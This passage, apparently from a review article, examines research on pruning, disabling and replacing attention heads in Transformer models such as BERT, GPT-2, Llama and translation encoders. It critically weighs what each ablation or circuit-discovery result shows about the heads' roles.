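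This fits the idea that many sets of heads can be adequate as long as each set covers every job. It also suggests that the survivors should be more consistent when a task needs more of the heads, because fewer are spare. Nam's results show this pattern, with about half the heads facilitating on mathematics and a quarter on syntax, and far more heads facilitating in every seed on mathematics. The comparison is only suggestive because nobody has counted the features in either task.

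The simple model omits much of what matters in BERT or a translation model, including later layers that could compensate for a missing head. Its redundant heads also do harm because they add noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues note that redundant heads are eventually harmless in another theoretical model, which learns regression problems from examples in its input, so the effect of redundancy depends on the model.

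A model can need one head per feature without each head specialising in one feature. With ordinary softmax, the heads learned mixtures of features. They tended to learn single features only with a modified softmax in which all the heads share one normalisation, so that heads with nothing relevant to attend to contribute almost nothing. In a standard Transformer, the number of surviving heads could therefore match the number of features even if none of those heads corresponded to a single feature.

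## Removing or replacing heads by function, and pruning for one behaviour

Pruning may remove a head with a clear role because another head does the same job. To test the role more directly, researchers can choose heads by function, then remove them or replace them with a readable rule.

### Disabling heads in BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on seven GLUE tasks and disabled its heads one at a time. They did this by giving every token equal weight rather than setting the head's output to zero, so the head still passed on an average of the whole input. This tests the attention pattern more than the head itself. If accuracy holds up, the model doesn't need that head to weight tokens differently, but it may still need the average.

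On every task, disabling certain heads improved the score. The gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC, and disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points. These gains are weak evidence that the heads were harmful. RTE's validation set has only 277 examples, so 3.2 points is about nine answers, and the best of 144 noisy results will usually be positive by chance. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a head improved the score even on average. Picking the best of many noisy results can't explain that, but an unluckily low score for the full model could, because all 144 heads are compared against it.

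Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on the kind of semantic information that links words such as "sell" to the buyer and the goods, because disabling either of the two heads that made these links did not lower accuracy on any task. But they disabled the two heads separately, so each could have compensated for the other. They also left out CoLA, and classifying film reviews may not require knowing who sold what to whom.

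They had more success starting from the heads that did matter. The models for STS-B and RTE depended on the same two heads, which gave high weights to words that appeared in both sentences. That role suits tasks that compare sentences. They found no similar interpretation for the important heads on other tasks.

*How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) tested whole classes of heads in BERT-large, grouped by the shape of their attention maps. The task was SQuAD, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. Without retraining, removing all the vertical heads lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 percent, while removing all the diagonal heads left the model unable to do the task. This is better evidence for the importance of BERT's positional heads than their presence among Prasanna's super-survivors, because it measures what happens without them. But the classes may differ in size, and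 retraining might have let other heads take over.

### Removing plausibility heads from GPT-2

In *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, Ryu (2023) selected heads in GPT-2 small for their sensitivity to semantic plausibility. Because a plate can shatter but a letter can't, a model should assign "shattered" a lower probability in "the letter that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered" than in the same sentence with "plate" in place of "letter". A head qualified if it gave more attention from the verb to the plausible noun than to the implausible one in over 70 percent of comparisons, both for the verb's object ("plate" or "letter") and for a distractor ("cup" or "tie"). The paper reports 18 such heads but lists 19.

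Ryu measured the model's behaviour by surprisal, $-\log_2 P(\text{word})$, which rises by one bit each time the word's probability halves. The table shows how many bits an implausible noun added to the verb's surprisal. For the random control, Ryu averaged surprisals over 100 sets of heads.

| Heads removed | Verb's own noun | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 1.57 |
| 18 random heads | 2.40 | 1.70 |
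| Head 10 of layer 0 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| All plausibility heads | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Without the plausibility heads, neither effect was statistically significant. With random heads missing, both were.

Ryu then removed the plausibility heads one by one, starting with those that picked the plausible noun most often, and the distractor effect shrank gradually. The effect of the verb's own noun collapsed when Ryu removed head 10 of layer 0, though this head was not especially good at picking plausible nouns. The head mattered for predicting words in general. Removing it raised the average surprisal on a Hans Christian Andersen story from 5.47 to 7.27, whereas for 95 percent of heads the change was less than 0.1.

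This weakens the random control. If Ryu drew the random sets from all 144 heads, only one in eight would have contained head 10 of layer 0, while the plausibility set always did. Much of the difference between 0.77 and 2.40 bits could therefore come from one general-purpose head. Random sets that all included it would have been a fairer comparison. The distractor results are better evidence for the label, because removing that head alone barely changed them, whereas removing the full set halved them.

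Components smaller than heads can show a clearer link between a grammatical role and behaviour. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected, in each of seven language models, the 1 percent of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon. Removing them lowered performance on grammaticality judgements by an average of 7.61 percent, compared with 1.68 percent for random units. The drop was 20.91 percent in Gemma but 0.76 percent in DeepSeek. These units are not heads, so a model may depend on specialised units for grammar without depending on specialised heads.

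### What replacement adds

Removing a head can show that a model needs it, but not that its label explains why. Suppose a head usually attends to the previous token, and removing it raises the loss by 2. The damage could come from losing the previous token or from losing some rarer behaviour that the label leaves out. If a rule that always attends to the previous token raises the loss by only 0.2, the label accounts for most of the head's usefulness. The share that the rule recovers is

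$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rule}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{removed}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}$$

which is 0.9 here. The measure is useful only when removal does real damage. If the model works equally well without the head, almost any harmless rule will seem to replace it.

Replacing a head's attention with a rule also replaces only part of the head. The rule determines which tokens the head attends to, but the learned value and output matrices still determine what the head passes on.

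### Fixed patterns in translation encoders

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained translation models in which most encoder heads could not learn where to attend. The models had six encoder layers of eight heads, like Voita's. In every layer, seven heads followed fixed patterns:

- all attention on the current token, the previous token or the next token (three heads)
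- attention on the tokens further left, or further right, with more weight on nearer ones (two heads)
- attention across the whole sentence, weighted towards its start or its end (two heads)

In the heads that covered a range of tokens, the weights grew with the cube of the position. For example, the sixth token's left-context head covered the first four tokens with weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64. The eighth head stayed learnable in the main version but always attended to the last token in another. The decoder learned all its attention as usual.

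The table gives BLEU scores for models with six decoder layers. The German models were trained on 2.9 million sentences and the Vietnamese one on 133,000.

| Encoder heads per layer | English–German | German–English | Vietnamese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 26.15 |
| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 29.16 |
| 8 fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 28.97 |
| 1 learned | 23.87 | 30.17 | 25.03 |

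Replacing all the encoder's learned attention with fixed patterns lowered BLEU by less than half a point in German and raised it by almost three points in Vietnamese, where the model had little data to learn such patterns from. Even with 11.5 million German–English sentences, fixing seven heads lowered BLEU by only 0.60 from German to English and 0.23 from English to German.

Raganato and colleagues disabled each pattern throughout the encoder of a trained model to see which ones mattered. In the German models, the score fell by just over three points without the previous-word pattern, by 1.4 to 2.1 points without the next-word pattern, and by less than one point without the learned head.

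These results support part of Voita's conclusion. Positional attention is useful, and a readable rule can supply it. But the version with eight fixed heads translated about as well as the others, even though none of its encoder heads could track subjects, objects or rare words. A translation model can therefore do without syntactic encoder heads if it trains without them from the start, though an ordinary model may still come to depend on the ones it learns.

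BLEU could miss the loss of a specific ability, so Raganato's group also tested whether models scored a correct translation higher than one with a deliberate error. For ambiguous words, the model with six decoder layers chose the right sense 83.1 percent of the time with all heads learned and 83.4 percent with seven fixed. Disabling the remaining learned head lowered this to 81.6 percent. With one decoder layer, the corresponding scores were 80.4, 79.3 and 76.1 percent. A second test of word senses gave similar results, and the models also did worse on long sentences without the learned head.

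Subject–verb agreement held up better. With six decoder layers, accuracy did not visibly differ between encoders with learned heads, those with fixed heads and those with the learned head disabled, even when the subject was far from the verb. But with one decoder layer, disabling the learned head lowered accuracy. A deep decoder can apparently make up for a simple encoder, as it may also have done in Voita's pruned models. The tests with a disabled head probably overstate the need for learned attention, because those models had trained with the head in place. The group did not report word-sense or agreement results for the version trained with eight fixed heads.

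Fixing the decoder's attention as well may be riskier. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) replaced self-attention in both the encoder and decoder with bell-shaped weights centred on nearby tokens. BLEU did not fall significantly, but the models with learned attention handled long-distance subject–verb agreement better. One likely reason is that a verb in the translation has to agree with a subject the decoder has already written. Replacing decoder-to-encoder attention in the same way lowered BLEU by 5 to 10 points, which is consistent with decoder-to-encoder heads surviving pruning with Voita's gates.

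### Programs in place of learned attention

Training a new model with fixed attention patterns cannot show what the heads of an existing model do. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* fitted a readable Python program to each of the 1,664 heads in four trained models (BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B). For each head, the researchers gave a language model examples of the head's attention on simple children's stories. The language model wrote a program to predict that attention from the text alone, then revised it once based on its errors.

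The researchers scored each program by comparing its attention map with the real one. They added up the smaller of the two weights for every pair of tokens, then divided by the sum of the larger weights. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one, a program that attends only to the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. The best programs averaged 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama, although an appendix gives lower averages of 0.61 and 0.67 for the first two. BERT's heads were the hardest to fit. For 96 percent of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one written for a different head, so many of the programs describe a pattern common to several heads more than the role of a particular head.

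The researchers then replaced heads with their best programs, starting with the heads whose programs fit most closely. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 percent on average across the three models other than BERT. Setting the same heads to zero did more damage in GPT-2 and Llama at every level tested. In TinyLlama, programs did better than removal only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or removed.

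A second control gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a positional rule for a syntactic head. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent by the time the first 5 to 10 percent of heads had been replaced. The rules therefore have to be roughly right, but this control is easy to beat, because a head that passes on the wrong information can do more harm than one that passes on nothing.

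On six multiple-choice tests of reasoning and general knowledge, all four models kept their scores with 30 to 40 percent of their heads replaced. This is weak support for the programs, because simply removing the heads gave nearly the same scores until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each test also used only 200 questions, too few to detect a loss of a few points. The perplexity results are better evidence that the programs capture something the models use.

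The order of replacement matters here too, because many of the closest fits were programs that attend mainly to the first token, and heads of that kind are often easy to remove. Comparing the effect of replacing only GPT-2's syntactic heads with the effect of removing them would address the pruning dispute more directly, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

### Pruning for one behaviour

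GLUE tasks and translation require many abilities, so a head could survive pruning for any of several reasons. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* pruned for much narrower behaviours. One was the task that had revealed GPT-2's backup heads, in which a sentence mentions two names, one of them twice, and the model has to end it with the name that has appeared only once.

The method learns Hard Concrete gates like Voita's, but closing a gate doesn't set a component's output to zero. The model also processes a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer, and the gate $m$ mixes the component's outputs on the two prompts:

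$$h = m\,h^{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\,h^{\text{corrupted}}$$

Closing a gate replaces a component's output with its output on the altered prompt. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the gates, closing as many as possible while preserving the model's predictions.

| Behaviour in GPT-2 small | Heads left, of 144 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the name | 34 | 95.8% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" to match a name | 32 | 98.4% |
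| Giving a war an end year later than its start | 9 | 99.2% |

In Llama-3.2-1B, 58 of 512 heads survived on the name task. For the surviving heads in the last layers, the researchers checked which name each head attended to and whether its output directly raised or lowered the score of the right name relative to the wrong one. Some heads attended to the right name and promoted it, while others attended to the repeated name and suppressed it. Earlier researchers had found similar roles by hand in GPT-2.

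This is the clearest case of pruning that leaves heads with readable roles, but the criteria for those roles are loose. The scheme classifies heads by which of the two names they mostly attend to and whether their output raises or lowers the score. It has a role for each of the four combinations, so almost any late head that attended to a name would get one. The analysis also describes two heads inconsistently, first as attending to the repeated name and later as attending to the other one. The researchers did not apply the same labels to the pruned heads, so the proportion of readable heads among them is unknown.

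The method also favours heads that are easy to interpret. If a head produces the same output on both prompts, closing its gate changes nothing, even when the model could not work without it. A head that helps to process grammar on every prompt could therefore be pruned, while heads that carry the names would remain. This is useful for explaining how the model picks a name, but surviving this method does not mean the same thing as surviving Voita's. Such a difference in method can reverse a result, as in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), where setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

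A narrow behaviour can also depend on a head with a grammatical role. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traced subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B to about a dozen feed-forward neurons and one attention head in layer 13. The head carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the position where the model predicts the verb. Its role is easy to describe because agreement requires moving only one piece of information between words.

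Nam and colleagues tried to isolate behaviours without assuming the heads' roles in advance. A gate may stay open only because nothing pushes it closed, so they fitted the gates of each Llama 3 model twice, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close.

| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Open | Open |
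| Interfering | Closed | Closed |
| Irrelevant | Open | Closed |

Nam's group then used gates to separate two abilities, learning a task from examples and following written instructions. A model can learn that it should turn singular words into plurals either from ten examples or from an instruction. The group fitted gates on five word tasks to preserve one ability and destroy the other, then tested the gates on a sixth task. When they preserved learning from examples, accuracy on plurals fell only from 98 to 92 percent with examples, but from 98 percent to zero with instructions. When they preserved following instructions, accuracy with examples fell to zero, but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21 percent.

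These gates identify a set of heads by what the model can no longer do when they are removed. As Nam and colleagues acknowledge, the gates do not show what any head in the set computes. Narrowing the objective can therefore link a group of heads to a function without making any single head easier to interpret.

### Whether several sets can produce the same behaviour

Nam's syntax results suggest that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. In each model, more than two thirds of the heads were facilitating in at least one run, and 51 to 59 percent were interfering in at least one. Those shares total more than 100 percent, so at least 19 percent of the heads in every model must have received both labels.

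The surviving heads on the name task were much more stable, but a search can keep finding the same set even when other sets would also work. To look for other sets, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one set of connections in GPT-2 that could complete the names, then searched again with a penalty on reusing any of those connections.

The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4 percent of the total. The model gave the right name every time when either set was kept and all other connections were set to zero. The sets shared only 96 connections. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46, so the overlap was small but still above chance, even though the second search discouraged it. As the researchers collected more sets, up to 20, the number of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

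This shows that no single set of connections is necessary for the name task. It is weaker evidence about heads, because two sets can link the same heads in different ways. The search may also build a new solution instead of finding one the model already uses. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* gives this risk as a reason not to set components to zero. One set that Chen's group found had just three connections, which seems more like a shortcut than a full account of how GPT-2 normally chooses a name.

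*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) separates three reasons why searches can return different sets. The search may be unstable, several minimal sets may carry out the same computation, or the model may have independent pathways for the task. Finding two adequate sets does not distinguish the last two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to remove each set alone and then both together, and check whether the model fails only when both are gone. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, alternative sets were common on inputs where a model was unsure of its answer and less common where it was confident.

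Some small sets of connections fail even after further training. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) repeatedly pruned connections and retrained the model to concentrate a behaviour in as few of them as possible. The smallest resulting circuits, with at most 16 connections, reached 96.5 percent accuracy, while random sets of the same size reached 0.1 percent after up to 2,000 steps of retraining. When the researchers replaced a head with another from the same layer, median accuracy fell by 62 points, and 30 of the 32 condensed circuits did no better than chance. The drop shows how specialised the chosen heads had become, but the model had been retrained to rely on them, and other heads might have worked as well if it had trained with those instead.
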